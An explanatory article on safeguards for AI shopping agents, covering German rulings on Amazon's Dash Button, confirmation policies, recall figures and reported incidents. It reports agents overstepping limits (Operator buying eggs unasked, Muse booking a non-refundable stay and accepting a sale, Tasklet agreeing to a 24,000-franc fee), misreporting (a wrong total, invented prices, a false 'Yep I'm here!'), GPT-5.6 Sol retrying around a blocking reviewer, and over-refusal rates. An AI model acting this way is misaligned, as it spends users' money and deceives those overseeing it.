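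Amazon's terms allowed the price, tax, delivery cost and seller to change between setting up a Dash Button and pressing it, and let the company send a similar item if the chosen one was unavailable. Associated Press' *Court orders Amazon to end Wi-Fi button purchases in Germany* (2019) reports that the brand could also change. But the substitution clause quoted in OLG München's *Unzulässigkeit des Angebots eines "Dash Buttons" für Bestellungen bei Amazon* (2019) limits replacements to the same brand, though the pack size may differ slightly.

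A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sued Amazon over its Dash button and won in March 2018. Amazon lost its appeal in January 2019. German law requires a shop to label an order button with the words "order with obligation to pay", or something equally clear, and to give the product's main features and total price immediately before the order. The appeal judges found that the Dash button broke both rules. They also struck down Amazon's clauses on changed prices and substitutes as unclear. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Amazon's last complaint in October 2020.

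Amazon let customers cancel an order free of charge within 15 minutes, according to the law firm Stadler Völkel, and its app sent a notification with the missing details after each press. The lower court considered that notification irrelevant because the customer needed the details before ordering, according to Stadler and Königseder. Showing the details once, at set-up, was not enough either.

Amazon also tried to use an exemption for household goods that a trader, such as a milkman, delivers on frequent, regular rounds, according to Legal Patent. The judges did not accept it for the Dash button.

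People in the technology sector criticised the ruling as harsh, according to SKW Schwarz's *Ordering at the push of a button*. It probably was harsh for someone who bought the same detergent every month, since a few cents' difference hardly matters and cancelling was free. Amazon could have put the required words on a label, but showing the current price would have required a screen or a glance at the phone, which the button was meant to avoid.

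The Vienna commercial court applied similar reasoning to voice orders, finding Amazon's ordering process unlawful for both Alexa and the Dash button. Customers had not received the price and other details in advance, and had not expressly confirmed that their order required payment, according to VKI's *Bestellmodus bei Amazons „Alexa“ und „Dash-Button“ nicht gesetzeskonform* (2021). Amazon withdrew its appeal on this point. It had already improved Alexa's ordering process during the case, and by 2021 it had stopped selling the buttons.

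The FTC's order allowed Apple to get a parent's consent once, in advance, and then bill for later purchases within stated limits, but under the Munich ruling Amazon could not rely on the information it had shown at set-up, even though the customer had picked the exact product.

### What each remedy stops

No single remedy would have prevented all of these purchases. The remedies were not tested against each other in these cases, so the comparison below is mostly inferred from how each one works.

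| Remedy | What it stops | What it can miss | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken code | A television, or a child who doesn't know the code | Anyone who has overheard it | A few seconds per order |
| Voice recognition | A broadcast or an unfamiliar visitor | A similar voice, or a misheard request from the owner | Each person must enrol, and the device may reject the right voice |
| Password for every purchase | A child without the password | A parent who types it without reading | One entry per purchase, tiresome for small ones |
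| Order summary before payment | A wrong item or price, if the buyer reads it | A child who accepts it | A short pause, and often a screen |
| Easy returns | Nothing, though they reduce the loss | Charges nobody notices | None when ordering, but time afterwards |

A spoken code would have blocked both Brooke and the television presenter in the dollhouse case, although Brooke could have learned it by hearing her parents use it. Voice recognition saves adults from repeating a code, but it only identifies the speaker, so it wouldn't prevent a purchase if Alexa mistook an adult's joke for an order.

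Requiring a password for every purchase is safer than letting one password cover all purchases for a set period, but people may tire of typing it for a string of 99-cent items. Amazon required a password only for purchases above $20, which avoided that problem but let small charges add up. A daily spending limit would have dealt with this better than a limit on each purchase.

An order summary works only if the person who can agree to the charge sees it. In games on Apple's App Store, the child saw the price, but the parent who typed the password did not. Showing the parent the price on the password screen would have been a small change and would have fixed most of the problem.

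Easy returns are a good backup for physical goods when other safeguards fail to prevent an unintended purchase. A dollhouse on the doorstep is hard to overlook, and the customer can return it unopened, though someone may eat food such as cookies before it can be returned. Returns help much less with a $2 charge for virtual coins, which is easy to miss on a long card statement.

### What a language-model agent adds

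The older systems failed mainly by misreading a trigger or acting without consent. Little else could go wrong in most of them, because the product was chosen in advance. The Dash button customer picked the detergent at set-up, and the game's developer set the item and price of each in-app purchase. Alexa had more discretion, since it chose a particular model to fill an order for "a dollhouse".

A language-model agent can choose the shop, item, pack size and delivery speed, and the fees that come with them. A user might approve an order for a dozen eggs and still receive the wrong eggs from an expensive shop with a rush-delivery charge. A code or voice check can't catch this, because the right person approved the order. The order summary therefore matters more, and it has to include choices the user may not know the agent made.

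The San Diego speakers reportedly mistook a television presenter's voice for their owner's. Prompt injection exploits a similar confusion in AI agents, which can mistake text on a web page for their user's instructions. A spoken code helps prevent orders triggered by a television because the presenter doesn't know the code. It offers less protection once an agent has permission to buy, because planted text could still change what the agent buys.

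Standing permission lets an agent make repeated purchases without asking each time, much as Apple's window allowed repeated in-app charges after one password entry, but on a larger scale. The terms of the FTC's order are a sensible starting point for such permission, although they bind only Apple and cover only in-app charges. An agent's user would need to know which purchases the permission covers, how long it lasts, which account will be charged and how to cancel it. Because the agent also chooses the shop and the delivery option, the permission should list the allowed shops and set a price limit that includes fees.

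## Confirmation steps before an agent buys

A shopping agent may have chosen the shop, the item and the delivery slot before it reaches the checkout, so the confirmation step is often the user's first chance to correct those choices. The agent's developer must decide which actions need approval, what the user sees, what stops the agent from going ahead without an answer, and whether the user can approve some purchases in advance. OpenAI described its decisions for Operator in detail and has published test results for several later models.

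### Which actions need approval

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report on its Operator agent, describes how the company sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily the user could undo them. When Operator shops for shoes, for example, searching does no harm, but ordering the wrong pair costs the user money or at least means they have to return it. OpenAI therefore wanted Operator to get approval before completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event.

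Operator had to ask the user before "the final step of any task with external side effects", which included submitting a purchase or making an appointment. It was told not to ask before adding items to a cart. These instructions were in its system prompt, the text that the model receives before the user's request. The security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained a copy, and the programmer Simon Willison quoted from it in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*.

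Operator could search for the dozen eggs, pick a carton and add it to the cart without asking the user anything, then stop for approval before placing the order. This makes sense for groceries, because a carton is easy to remove from the cart and answering 20 questions about 20 items would be slower than shopping by hand. But a single approval has to cover every choice the agent has made, so a user who checks only the total could easily miss that the eggs are medium.

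An agent could instead ask for approval only when something is unusual, such as a new shop or a substitute product. This would interrupt the user less often, but it would work only if the agent detected the unusual detail. An agent that misreads "a dozen" as "half a dozen" would not detect a mismatch between the order and the request, so it would not ask. If the agent needs approval for every order, the user can catch this kind of mistake by checking the order.

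Agents should also get the user's approval for some steps before the purchase. Typing a phone number into a form may disclose it before any order exists, and accepting a free trial to save on delivery can lead to a monthly charge. Operator's instructions, for example, required it to check with the user before following instructions in an email or on a website, a rule meant to stop prompt injection.

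### Takeover mode, supervised sites and refused tasks

The user could take control of Operator's browser at any point, not only to enter passwords and card details in takeover mode (Axios, *OpenAI's new Operator will do web tasks for you*, 2025). Typing in a card number is a kind of approval, because the agent can't pay until the user has done it. A shop that has saved the user's card doesn't offer this protection, because the agent may only need to click the order button.

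OpenAI required closer supervision on sites where it thought mistakes could do more damage, such as email services. On those sites, Operator ran in "watch mode" and paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page. ChatGPT agent stayed in watch mode for the rest of the task once it had entered a sensitive site, such as a logged-in email or bank account.

Watch mode requires the user to stay at the screen while the agent works but doesn't ask them to decide anything, so a bored user may still miss a mistake. Taking up the user's time this way may be reasonable when the agent is using a bank account, but it would defeat the purpose of having an agent buy groceries.

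Operator was supposed to refuse some tasks, including banking transactions and stock trades, even if the user approved them. On artificial test requests, it refused 94% of the high-risk tasks it should have refused. The instructions Rehberger obtained also ruled out alcohol, cigarettes, weapons and gambling, so users who wanted wine with their groceries would have had to order it themselves.

Agents can refuse too often or too rarely. OpenAI reports that on one of its tests, the first Operator model wrongly refused 30% of the time and its successor, o3 Operator, 13%. ChatGPT agent was less reliable at refusing high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers. It refused 89% of them, compared with 92% for the first Operator model and 98% for o3 Operator.

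### What the user sees

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks Operator to delete all the emails under a certain label in Gmail. Operator replies that it has selected them and asks whether to delete them. The message doesn't give the number of emails, so the user has to look at the browser view to see that two are selected.

A similar message for groceries would be "I've filled your cart. Should I place the order?" It would presumably pass a test of whether the agent asks for approval, but it tells the user almost nothing about the order. A more useful message would show the full order, including fees and delivery details, and point out any choices the user hadn't specified, such as the size of the eggs.

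The order details shown to the user should come from the shop's order page or server where possible. If the agent writes the summary itself, it may repeat a mistake it made when it filled the cart. An agent that mistook medium eggs for large ones will describe them as large, and the user will approve the order without knowing that the cart contains medium eggs.

### Operator's mistakes without confirmations

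OpenAI tested Operator without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. Operator made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance, eight of which the user could have reversed within a few minutes.

The other five mistakes were harder to undo. Operator sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed email labels in bulk, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, and ordered the wrong item in a food delivery. Only the food order was a purchase, so these results are better evidence about office chores than about shopping. The sample is also small, so the true error rate could plausibly be between 8% and 21%, assuming no prompt led to more than one mistake.

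OpenAI then tested Operator's confirmation recall, which is how often the agent asks for approval when an action requires it. On 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, average recall was 92%. OpenAI also claimed that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%, but it didn't explain how it got that number.

In a simple model, the claimed 90% reduction in mistakes would require users to catch about 98% of mistakes when the agent asks them to confirm. If the agent is equally likely to ask whether or not it has made a mistake, confirmations prevent a share r × c of mistakes, where r is the confirmation recall (0.92) and c is the share of mistakes that users catch when asked. If users caught half, the reduction would be 46%.

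OpenAI measured r but reported no figure for c, so the 90% better describes what confirmations could achieve with a very attentive user than what they achieved in everyday use.

Recall also doesn't measure how often an agent asks unnecessary questions. An agent that asked for approval before every click would have 100% recall but be too tedious to use. OpenAI didn't publish a figure for how often Operator asked unnecessarily.

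### Recall from Operator to GPT-5.6

In May 2025, OpenAI repeated the test on o3 Operator and reported a recall of 94%, compared with 92% for the first model. It asked for approval in every financial transaction in the test. In July, ChatGPT agent scored 91.0% overall and 100% on financial transactions.

The July report also gave both Operator models lower scores than OpenAI had originally published, so the test or its scoring had probably changed. OpenAI considered ChatGPT agent's 91.0% an underestimate because the test had wrongly counted many of the agent's confirmations as misses.

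OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the newest recall figures. It covers three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and includes scores for earlier models such as GPT-5.5.

| Model | All actions requiring approval | Financial transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 92% (later given as 90.8%) | Not reported separately |
| o3 Operator, May 2025 | 94% (later given as 92.1%) | 100% |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91.0% | 100% |
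| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, July 2026 | 94% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, July 2026 | 93% | 100% |

General recall has barely changed in 18 months, although the models have become far more capable in other ways. Small changes between rows don't mean much because the tests may differ. Some of the remaining misses may also be scoring errors like those in the ChatGPT agent test. If so, actual recall was higher than these numbers from the start.

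The scores for financial transactions matter more to shoppers and are much higher, but OpenAI didn't report how many transactions it tested. If the 607 Operator tasks were spread evenly, each category had about 30. An agent that asks for confirmation in all 30 could still have a true miss rate of almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Perfect scores for several models make such a high rate unlikely, but a rate of 1% or 2% is still possible, and two of the GPT-5.6 models did sometimes fail to ask.

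### The chance of a missed approval over many purchases

Even a low miss rate adds up. Suppose an agent asks for approval with probability r at each purchase, and that a miss at one purchase doesn't affect the next. The chance that it asks at all n purchases is r multiplied by itself n times, or rⁿ. The chance of at least one missed approval is therefore

1 − rⁿ.

For r = 0.92 and n = 20, this is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81%. The chance passes 50% at the ninth purchase.

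| Recall | 5 purchases | 20 purchases | 50 purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 34% | 81% | 98% |
| 98% | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |

The 81% is probably too high for an ordinary shopper, because the 92% is an average over 20 kinds of action and later agents did better on financial transactions than on the rest. At the 98% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the chance of at least one missed approval over 20 purchases is 33%. Over a year of weekly grocery orders, the chance would still be better than even.

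Misses are unlikely to be independent, either. An agent may fail to recognise the order button at one shop and miss the approval there every time. As an extreme case, suppose 8% of users shop only at such a shop, and everyone else uses shops where the agent misses no approvals. Average recall is still 92%, but only 8% of users ever experience a missed approval, and they experience one at all 20 purchases.

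Real websites can also be harder than test pages. A shop may label its order button "Continue", or let customers buy with one click from the product page, so that the agent doesn't recognise the final step. A malicious page may try to make the agent skip asking for confirmation. These cases would push recall below the test result. Operator ordered eggs without approval in February 2025, so misses do happen outside the laboratory, but one order isn't enough to estimate how often.

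A missed approval does no harm if the user wanted exactly what the agent bought. If Operator's 13% error rate and 8% miss rate are independent, about 1% of tasks would combine a mistake with a missed approval. Over 20 tasks, the chance of at least one such case is about 19%, or 8% counting only mistakes that are hard to undo. These estimates are rough because the error rate comes from a mixture of tasks. They may also be too low, since an agent that has misread a page is probably more likely both to pick the wrong item and to overlook the need for approval.

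### What the instruction to ask adds

OpenAI trains its models to ask for approval and also gives them a written confirmation policy. GPT-5.6's policy is in the system message with the model's other instructions, so OpenAI can change it quickly after finding a problem, and developers who build agents on the model can adjust it. One grocery app might require approval for every order, while another might allow repeat orders without it. A customer therefore can't use a recall score for the model alone to predict how either app will behave.

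OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares models with and without the confirmation policy. OpenAI gave the models computer and browser tasks in realistic workplace applications, such as email, messaging and sales software. The tasks were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. The table shows how often the models made unauthorised transactions.

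| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The written policy prevented at least four-fifths of the unauthorised transactions by the GPT-5.6 models. It made less difference to Astra, which made far fewer of them without the policy. With the policy, which users get by default, Astra did only slightly better than Terra. OpenAI gives no margins of error, so that difference may be due to chance.

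These results show that the strongest agents still sometimes complete transactions without authority after being told when to ask. They are the closest published equivalent for OpenAI's dots, which run on Astra and can order groceries. But OpenAI designed the tasks to cause trouble and set them in workplaces, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a dot will make an unauthorised purchase. The 4.3% also can't be used as an ordinary miss rate in the formula for 20 purchases.

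### Approval that the agent can't skip

Like training, written instructions don't prevent the agent from clicking the order button without asking. Willison was amused that OpenAI relied on an instruction to keep Operator from solving CAPTCHAs.

A separate program can watch the agent and stop it. Operator had a monitor that read the current screenshot and paused the agent if it found something suspicious. Willison (2025) describes a case in which the monitor detected the text "I can assist with any user request" and waited for the user to choose "Mark safe and resume". The agent could not override the pause. But the monitor looked for signs of prompt injection, so it would not flag an ordinary checkout page that listed the wrong eggs.

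OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can use a second model to review certain commands and block those it considers unsafe. When OpenAI tested how agents react to a block, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and in 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. Astra made no such attempts. Blocks on shopping agents likewise need to work even if the agent keeps trying.

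A payment system can block an order until the user approves it. Suppose a user's eggs cost $6 and delivery costs $4. The agent fills the cart, and the shop sends the $10 total to the payment software, which displays it on the user's phone. The software issues a payment token for $10 at that shop only after the user approves. If the agent clicks the order button before then, the order fails because the agent has no token to pay with. ChatGPT Wallet's biometric check can work this way if no payment goes through without it.

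The token also limits what prompt injection can do. If planted text makes the agent add a second carton after the approval, the total rises to $16, which the token doesn't cover. If only the model enforced approval, the same text might make the agent add the carton and skip asking the user.

A payment system can't verify that an order contains the right items. If an agent orders medium eggs instead of large ones at the same price, the total doesn't change and the charge goes through. To catch the mistake, the user needs to see the items as well as the total, and the approval has to cover that exact cart. Grocery prices can also change after the order is placed, when the picker replaces an item or weighs the fruit. The payment software then has to request approval again or allow a margin above the approved total, and an agent's mistake can go unnoticed if it falls within that margin.

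The block also applies only to payments that use the token. An agent logged in at a shop with a saved card can pay without it. A restaurant booking may need no payment now but carry a fee if nobody turns up, and a free trial may not charge until a month later. In those cases the user still depends on the model to ask for confirmation.

For ordinary purchases, I think the payment system should enforce the approval, so that users don't have to rely on the agent to ask before spending their money. The agent's questions are still useful earlier, such as when it doesn't know which eggs the user wants. A missed question at that stage does less harm if the payment system still stops the order for approval before money leaves the account.

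### Do people read what they approve?

The usual objection to confirmation steps is that people will tap "approve" without looking. Research on other kinds of prompts partly supports this. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the permissions list when installing an app. Only 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

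But people heed some prompts more than others. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million browser security warnings. Chrome users continued past about 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, while Firefox users continued past about a third. Users of both browsers were much more likely to heed warnings about malware. The two browsers have different users, so we can't attribute the whole gap between them to design.

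Neither study involved shopping agents. An order summary is easier to understand than an app permission, and it concerns the user's own money, so people will probably read it more carefully, at least at first. But the summary will usually be correct, and someone who has approved 15 correct grocery orders has little reason to study the sixteenth. The share of mistakes that users catch, c, may therefore fall as agents improve and the remaining mistakes become harder to spot.

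Adding more prompts is a poor way to fix an agent's failures to ask for approval if users then check each prompt less carefully. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent asks before 92% of its mistakes take effect and users catch 70% of the ones they see. Confirmations then prevent about 64% of mistakes. If the developer adds enough prompts to raise the 92% to 99%, but users then catch only half of the mistakes they see, confirmations prevent only about 50%.

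Prompts also take time, but a single approval takes little. A user who spends 20 seconds checking each of 20 orders spends less than seven minutes in total, and returning one wrong TV could easily take longer. The time saving disappears when the agent asks about every item or the user has to watch it work. Someone who buys the same eggs every Friday may find even one prompt a week pointless because they always approve it.

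Standing permission suits that customer better. They could approve the same carton from the same shop each week for up to $12 including delivery, and the agent would ask only if the shop, the product or the price changed. Prompts would be rarer, and each would contain something new, which gives the customer a reason to read it. The payment software should enforce the limits on shop and price, because an agent that sometimes fails to ask may also exceed the limits. It should also cap the number of orders, because otherwise it would allow five mistaken $12 orders in one week.

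## Reported purchases and deals made without the user's approval

A few people have publicly described an agent buying something or agreeing to a deal without their approval. In some cases the agent never asked. In others, the user had given a standing permission that covered more than they realised, or instructions that were hard to satisfy together.

### The $31 eggs

In early February 2025, the technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler was testing Operator, then available only on OpenAI's $200-a-month plan. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), he describes asking it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He gave it his address and logged in to his grocery delivery accounts so that it could search them, without thinking about the credit cards he had saved there.

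Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator switched to Instacart, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to an Instacart purchase.

| Item | Charge |
|---|---|
| A dozen large white eggs | $13.19 |
| Delivery fee | $7.99 |
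| Service fees | $4.00 |
| Tip | $3.00 |
| Priority fee | $3.00 |
| Bag fee | $0.25 |
| Total | $31.43 |

The eggs made up only 42% of the bill. The tip and priority fee added $6, although Fowler hadn't asked for fast delivery. Operator declined an offer of an Instacart membership.

Operator may not have found the cheapest eggs, either. To reach Mercato's minimum, Fowler would have needed four of the $5.99 cartons, which come to $23.96 before fees. Four dozen eggs from Mercato might have cost about as much as the one dozen he got.

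Operator reported the purchase afterwards but gave the total as $19.68, which was $11.75 too low. Fowler thinks Instacart's checkout screen probably obscured some of the fees. That can't be the whole explanation, because no combination of the listed fees adds up to $19.68 with the price of the eggs. Operator may also have misread a number, or the screen may have shown an earlier estimate.

OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", and promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations. The word "occasionally" suggests that OpenAI knew of other misses, which fits its own tests, where Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it.

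Fowler's request was slightly ambiguous, since asking for eggs "I can have delivered" and giving an address could sound like the start of an order. This might help explain why Operator bought the eggs, but not why it skipped the required question.

### An Airbnb booking and two near misses

A Meta employee reported that the company's AI agent, Muse, booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission, according to *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions by Muse. The article doesn't give the price, the dates or the original request for the booking.

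Muse is supposed to ask for approval before it spends money, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only*. Meta also built a second agent that monitors Muse's planned actions and makes it seek authorisation "in certain cases", according to Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026). The monitor may have missed the Airbnb booking, or the booking may not have been a case that required authorisation. The employee may also have given broad permission earlier and forgotten.

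PPC Land also reports that an independent inspection of Muse's code found three checkout paths. A permission prompt that works on one path could be missing from another, though nothing published shows which path the booking took. The most natural reading of "without permission" is that the prompt was missing, but one sentence about an internal post is weak evidence.

The Airbnb stay was probably harder to put right than Fowler's order because it was non-refundable. An agent should ask the user before accepting non-refundable terms, even if the user has approved other bookings in advance.

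Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the examples in the Reuters investigation "isolated incidents" and said the company tests Muse extensively and keeps improving its protections. Under Meta's terms of service, users are responsible for what the agent does.

Employees also reported that Muse had told users about transactions that never happened, and that users had lost money because it made up prices for products they did buy. The user has to check the shop account or card statement to find out whether a reported purchase happened.

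At least one unwanted order failed. In July 2025, Amanda Williamson of Deloitte's AI institute in New Zealand asked an agent to order her a pavlova, a meringue dessert. A few minutes later, it had filled her cart with ingredients instead and tried to charge an old credit card, Fonseka reports in *AI agents are coming, and one already tried to buy pavlova ingredients*. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414* describes a columnist's near miss with Muse in September 2026.

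### A keyboard sale on Facebook Marketplace

In September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology YouTuber in Toronto, was selling a Logitech keyboard for CA$15 on Facebook Marketplace. He let Muse handle the inquiries and gave it his building's address for pickup. Muse let him grant either one-time or lasting permission to send Marketplace messages, and he chose "Allow Always", according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026).

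Muse gave a buyer the address and accepted what Robb later called a lowball price. The buyer said he would come between 8 and 10 that evening. NDTV Profit reconstructs what happened next from Robb's screenshots. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 and sent several messages, but Robb was out. At 9:27, the buyer received the automatic reply "Yep I'm here!" He left at 9:38 and gave Robb a bad rating.

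The buyer had driven 30 minutes to get there, according to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*. Muse apologised to the buyer from Robb's account and only then told Robb what had happened, according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. Robb found out late that night. He told Muse never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him.

Robb at first said he had not approved sharing his address or making the deal, and TechRadar reported that Muse had acted without permission. He then reviewed the activity with Meta and learned that "Allow Always" covered a reply template containing the address. David Singleton, an executive at Meta's AI division, said the company's review found "no breach of privacy controls". According to Robb, Meta plans to make the permission prompt clearer.

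Meta is right that Robb had authorised replies, and the buyer got the address in one. But Robb expected Muse to ask before using a reply to accept an offer or promise that someone would be at the door. That was reasonable, because permission to answer questions about a keyboard doesn't clearly include selling it.

Meta describes separate checks before Muse sends an email or makes a purchase. Agreeing to a sale in a Marketplace chat was neither, so Muse could do it under the standing permission. A better permission would let Muse answer questions about the keyboard's condition, for example, but require approval before it agreed to a price or a meeting.

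Clearer permissions would not have prevented Muse from falsely telling the buyer "Yep I'm here!", because Muse could not check whether Robb was at home. If Robb had approved the pickup and then been delayed, the same reply could have kept the buyer waiting outside.

Robb lost a CA$15 sale and some of his reputation as a seller, and the buyer lost more than an hour. They eventually cleared up the misunderstanding, and the buyer came back and bought something else. Confirmation steps protect the agent's user, but the other person in a deal may not know that an agent is involved, so Robb suggested labelling automatic replies "Sent By Muse".

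Muse has also used other permissions more broadly than users expected. Reuters worked with staff from the messaging app Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, to test whether Muse could read Signal messages. On an Android phone, it read them using its permission to see notifications. It also retrieved messages on an Apple laptop, but not on an iPhone. The test involved no purchase, but the testers reproduced what a Meta employee had described, so the evidence is stronger than a single user's account.

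### A speaking slot at Davos

Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small San Francisco start-up, wanted to give a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland. One January evening, he asked an agent from Tasklet, a company that automates routine business tasks, to arrange it, then went to bed.

While Heyneman slept, the agent looked up people connected with the event and texted them, according to The Star's *AI agents, they're fun, they're useful* (2026), which carries a New York Times report. Switzerland is nine hours ahead of San Francisco, so most of his night fell during their working day. The agent tried to negotiate a speaking slot, or at least coffee with people he wanted to meet. After a long conversation with a Swiss businessman, it secured a slot but agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, against Heyneman's original instructions. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping.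 Should you let them?* puts the fee at $30,000 and adds that he couldn't afford it.

Tasklet's founder, Andrew Lee, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user gives an agent conflicting instructions. For example, the agent may be unable to get the speaking slot a user asks for within the low budget the user sets.

Lee's explanation is plausible but general, and Tasklet has an interest in blaming the prompt. Heyneman's agent also had the acceptable alternative of arranging coffee. Even without an alternative, an agent that can't meet both conditions should check with the user before breaking one of them. Lee also said agents were "fundamentally hard to trust" and advised against using them for shopping for now.

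In an experiment, Dan Botero, head of engineering at Anon, a company that connects AI systems to other software, created an agent with OpenClaw, the open-source software on which Meta modelled Muse. He suggested that the agent try to get a government job. It needed money for a web address, so he gave it a virtual credit card with a limited budget and asked it to repay him.

Axios reports that the agent then started looking for any job, including ones Botero hadn't told it to get. It completed a trial copywriting assignment for a company that sells menopause supplements. The request for repayment seems to have led the agent to widen its search from one kind of job to any source of income. The card's spending limit didn't restrict what work the agent could take on.

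The keyboard sale and the Davos deal show a similar gap in payment controls. Requiring the user's approval before a payment doesn't stop an agent from offering 24,000 francs in a text message.

The agent's software could instead hold any message that accepts an offer until the user approves it. This is harder than holding a payment, because the software has to recognise an acceptance in ordinary conversation. For example, "Sounds good, see you at eight" commits the user to something without mentioning money. The software could more simply hold every message that contains a price, an address or a meeting time. This would interrupt the user more often, but it would probably have caught both deals.

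### How a user could notice sooner

In these cases, the agent usually did not tell the user promptly about the purchase or deal, so the user found out later or from another source. The table lists checks users could have made, sorted by the likely cause of the problem.

| Likely cause | Main reported cases | What to check beforehand | Early sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent didn't ask | Eggs, Airbnb stay | Whether the agent can reach a saved card | A card alert, or an email from the shop |
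| A standing permission covered too much | Keyboard sale | "Always allow" settings and reply templates | A message the user didn't write, or a buyer asking about a time |
| Instructions conflicted | Davos slot | Whether the agent knows the budget and what to do if it can't meet it | The other side naming a price |

A card alert notified Fowler of the charge even though Operator failed to ask for his approval and then reported the wrong total. Alerts work best when they cover purchases of any size. They come after the charge, so they leave only a short time to cancel and may be too late for a non-refundable booking. A user who only wants to compare prices can also remove saved cards from the shop account first, or let the agent search without logging in where the shop allows it.

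Card alerts don't help when the agent makes a deal by message without any payment. Robb could have caught the keyboard sale by turning on notifications for his Marketplace conversations, since the buyer had said when he would come. Checking notifications loses some of the convenience of using an agent, but it takes much less time than handling every inquiry.

Robb sensibly added a rule that Muse must check with him before agreeing to a pickup, and Muse replied that it would follow it. But the rule is another written instruction, and agents sometimes fail to follow those. Turning off "Allow Always" would be safer if the software then blocks any reply he hasn't approved.

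A user can ask an agent to collect offers in a negotiation without accepting any. Heyneman could have asked his agent to report every price in the morning. He might have lost the speaking slot by answering late, but he couldn't afford it anyway. If an agent has to agree to something overnight, it needs a maximum price and a fallback, such as arranging coffee when a speaking slot costs too much.

Asking for the full cost can also reveal a mistake before any purchase. In the same week as the egg order, Fowler asked Operator to find a cheaper internet plan. It reported one for $13 a month, but the page showed a plan costing $13 less than the $68 he was paying. Fowler noticed the error by looking at the browser window. When he asked for the full price with taxes and fees, Operator gave the right total and found that it would rise by $16 after an introductory period.

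### What case reports can't show

These cases show that agents have made purchases and deals without the approval their users expected, but not how often this happens. Calculating a rate requires the total number of purchases as well as the number of unapproved ones. Muse had more than 10 million downloads within about two months, but Meta hasn't said how many orders Muse places. If one in 100,000 of those downloads had led to an unapproved purchase, there would be at least 100 cases, far more than the press has described. Unapproved purchases may therefore be very rare, but a fair number may also have gone unreported.

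The people who reported these cases are also unusual. They include a technology columnist, a YouTuber, a start-up founder and Meta employees who test Muse. They try new agents early, sometimes push them into odd situations, and have somewhere to publish the results. An ordinary customer may never notice a $3 charge for priority delivery they didn't want. On the other hand, orders that agents place correctly rarely make the news.

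Three reports repeat earlier coverage without adding an independent witness, which can make a few cases look like many. The NZ Herald reprinted Fowler's column, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* uses only that column as its source. The Hungarian site Infostart describes both Muse cases by summarising another Hungarian site's summary of an AOL article.

Outsiders also can't see what happened inside the model. Fowler could reconstruct what Operator bought but not why, and each possible explanation needs a different fix. Operator may have taken his request as an instruction to buy, treated his permission to add more eggs as permission to check out, or failed to recognise the order button. The model may also have produced a request for approval that the surrounding software didn't deliver.

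The AI Incident Database classifies the egg order as unintentional and attributes it to a "lack of capability or robustness". A machine assigned those labels, and the entry contains no record of Operator's internal workings, so they don't establish the cause. An agent's own explanation isn't much better evidence. Muse apologised to Robb and described what had gone wrong, but a model can write a convincing account of its mistake without having access to the cause.

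Company records are more useful. Before Robb and Meta examined the activity, the agent seemed to have sold the keyboard without any permission. The records showed that Robb had given a permission, so the question became what it covered. Similar records could change the explanation of the Airbnb booking, or show exactly what Heyneman told his agent about money. For the egg order, OpenAI would need to compare the screenshots the model received with the actions it returned, and check whether the model ever produced a request for approval.

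## How agents pay, and the limits set on their spending

When Operator bought Geoffrey Fowler's eggs without asking him, it used a card he had saved at Instacart, so his credit limit was almost the only cap on the bill. Other payment methods set much lower limits, and some prevent the agent from paying until the user approves. Several companies have since built payment tools for agents, but some of the spending rules they describe were still only planned in November 2026.

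### Five ways to pay

The table shows how each method usually works. Individual products differ in the details.

| Payment method | What the agent can see | The most it can spend | How the user revokes access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card saved at the shop | Usually the last four digits | The card's credit limit | Delete the card from the shop account, or log the agent out |
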